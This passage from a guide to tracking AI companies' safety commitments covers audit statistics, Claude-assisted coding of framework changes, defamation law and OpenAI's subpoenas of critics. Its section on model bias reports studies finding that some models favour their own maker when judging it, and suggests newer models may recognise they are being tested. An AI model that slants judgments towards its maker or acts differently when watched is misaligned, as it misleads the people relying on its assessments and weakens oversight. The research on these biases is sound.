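With the earlier stakes (L = 40 and g = 10), (p − q)L is about 18, which exceeds g, so this record would deter a breach. But the estimate is rough because so few entries were audited. If the auditor had found one more broken promise among the ten marked "kept", p would have been 0.40. By the table's figures, the tracker missed about 31 breaches, 21 of them among the undetermined entries, so getting more evidence for those entries would improve the tracker more than rechecking the "kept" verdicts.

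Lawsuits and leaks are less useful for this calculation. People sue over breaches, usually ones they already have evidence of, and hardly anyone goes to court to prove that a company kept its word, so such cases can reveal particular mistakes but not how common mistakes are. If OpenAI did leave most of its loss-of-control incidents undisclosed, as California alleges, p could be low for promises about such incidents. A tracker should change a verdict only after an admission, an audit or a court's finding, or after confirming the new evidence itself.

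If a former employee of Tarn later proves that September's testers had an older version, the tracker changes the verdict to "broken" and counts the original "cannot be determined" as a missed breach. It counts as missed even though the tracker did nothing wrong, because p measures what the record caught.

An audit has its own selection problem, since the companies that agree to one may be those with the least to hide.

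### Using language models to find changes

Anyone running a tracker of any size will want software to help with the reading. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) covers 74 past versions of privacy policies from 11 AI companies, with 3,463 edits to individual sentences, about 47 per version. Ordinary comparison software can find such edits, but someone still has to decide which ones matter.

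Companies' own summaries are not a reliable record of what changed. Zhu examined eight revisions of safety frameworks that came with an explanation and found that 64% of the material changes were not clearly announced, though in about half of those cases the company had mentioned the general area. Of the changes that weakened a commitment, 70% were not clearly announced, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, one Google DeepMind threshold had referred to AI progress accelerating to, say, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The company changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

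Zhu used Anthropic's model Claude for the first pass through 710 commitments. Claude needed more supervision in judging whether a company had announced a change than in judging how the commitment had changed, such as whether it was weaker or stronger. Zhu first reviewed 244 commitments individually and changed 56 judgments about the announcement but only 4 about the type of change. A later re-examination changed another 125 announcement judgments and 43 type judgments, about 18% and 6% of all 710. These weren't all the model's mistakes, because Zhu had accepted the earlier judgments and had also refined the rules after the first pass.

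Two other Claude models then judged a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed almost perfectly with the final answers on whether a change was material. Their chance-corrected agreement on whether the company had announced the change was only about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers often require for even tentative conclusions. No second person coded the commitments independently, so these figures measure the consistency of the judgments, not their accuracy.

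A model is therefore already useful for flagging changes, but less reliable for judging whether a company was open about them. It can also miss things, as the search agent for Stanford's transparency index did. A tracker should require the model to quote both versions word for word, and use ordinary software to check the quotations against the saved files. Zhu ran 2,130 such checks. They catch invented quotations but not bad reasoning, so a person still has to make the final judgment.

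### When the model's maker is on trial

Claude was also judging the policies of Anthropic, the company that made it. By Zhu's final count, 58 of the 86 material changes in Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite weren't clearly announced. That unflattering result is some reassurance against bias, but an unbiased coder might have counted more unannounced changes.

The concern is real. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models scored how favourable the answers were. The researchers registered their method in advance. On their scale, 1 means that a model always defended its maker and always condemned the other companies, and 0 means that it treated them all alike.

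| Maker | Estimated bias towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No clear evidence of any |

These numbers are small, but they are averages over many stories, and a slight bias could decide a close case like Tarn's September report. The newest models from the four biased companies showed the least bias. They may be fairer, or they may have been better at recognising that they were being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) found a similar self-favouring bias in some models' forecasts about AI, but the opposite bias in Google's Gemini. A tracker therefore can't correct for the problem by making every model a little harsher on its maker.

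Hiding company names probably reduces a model's bias towards its own maker. In Finke and Casper's experiment, the models that scored the answers weren't told which model had written each one, and they showed no bias towards their own makers. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever company they had been told was theirs, even when that was false. A tracker can replace company names with neutral labels and avoid telling the model who made it. It can also swap two companies' names in a document and check whether the verdict changes.

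Removing names won't always work, because a model may recognise a well-known safety framework from its wording. Finke and Casper advise researchers to use models from more than one company, or none at all. The simplest rule for a tracker is never to use a model to help judge the company that made it. The tracker should also be cautious about using competitors' models, since a bias against a rival would be just as damaging.

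### Defamation and the wording of verdicts

A company that dislikes a verdict may threaten to sue. In the United States, a company suing for defamation has to show that the tracker published a false statement of fact that harmed its reputation. If the court treats the company as a public figure, which is likely for a well-known AI developer, the company must also prove that the tracker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. English law is harder on publishers, who generally have to prove that a factual claim is true, though the company must first show that the claim caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss.

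The US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies false facts, so calling a verdict an opinion isn't enough to protect the tracker. Courts are much more willing to protect an opinion when the publisher sets out the true facts behind it, because readers can then judge for themselves. "Tarn broke its promise, because its report appeared on day 42" gives the fact behind the verdict, whereas "Tarn is hiding a failed test" implies that the tracker knows what was redacted. The tracker should also avoid writing that a company lied, because that is a claim about what somebody knew, or that it broke the law before a court has decided.

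Most American states have laws against suits meant to silence critics, often called SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). These laws typically let a defendant ask a judge to throw out a weak case early, and many make a company that sues and loses pay the defendant's legal fees. The protections vary by state, and federal courts don't apply all of them. They usually don't help someone subpoenaed in another party's lawsuit, because there is no claim against that person to dismiss. That person can object, or ask the judge to narrow or cancel the subpoena, but both can require a lawyer.

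### OpenAI's subpoenas

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, faced this problem in August 2025, when OpenAI subpoenaed it and its founder, Tyler Johnston. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. It subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

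OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding the Midas Project. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI also demanded the name of every other funder, with dates and amounts, and all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure, including confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston, the Midas Project's only employee, said it had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. OpenAI told Encode, which had worked on SB 53, to hand over its communications about that bill.

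Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was defending itself against a competitor who was trying to damage it for his own financial gain. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring. Kwon said the other groups also seemed to oppose it, and that Musk could in theory have been backing them. He added that the subpoena was not a separate lawsuit against Encode, and that having a sheriff's deputy deliver one is standard procedure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

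That explanation justifies asking each group whether Musk had funded or directed it, but not asking for every donor or for Encode's correspondence about a state safety bill. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such requests are "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. In August a judge who had allowed OpenAI to gather evidence about Musk's bid for the company said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for. By the end of that month a magistrate judge had blocked further evidence-gathering on the bid, as Koenig reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (2025). None of this proves that OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics, but the burden on a small group is much the same whatever the motive.

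As of October 2025, Johnston had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted. But when he then tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Nathan Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The subpoenas didn't silence the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework twice in 2026, but they may have deterred other groups. A tracker that fears legal costs has a reason to write "cannot be determined" when the evidence supports "broken", and this lowers p even if no one wins a case.

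A new tracker should buy insurance and find a lawyer before it publishes its first verdict. It should promise sources only as much confidentiality as it can legally provide, and store their names separately from its other files. If it wants to delete notes it no longer needs on a schedule, it has to set the schedule early and suspend it as soon as it expects a lawsuit or receives a subpoena, because destroying evidence then could be illegal.
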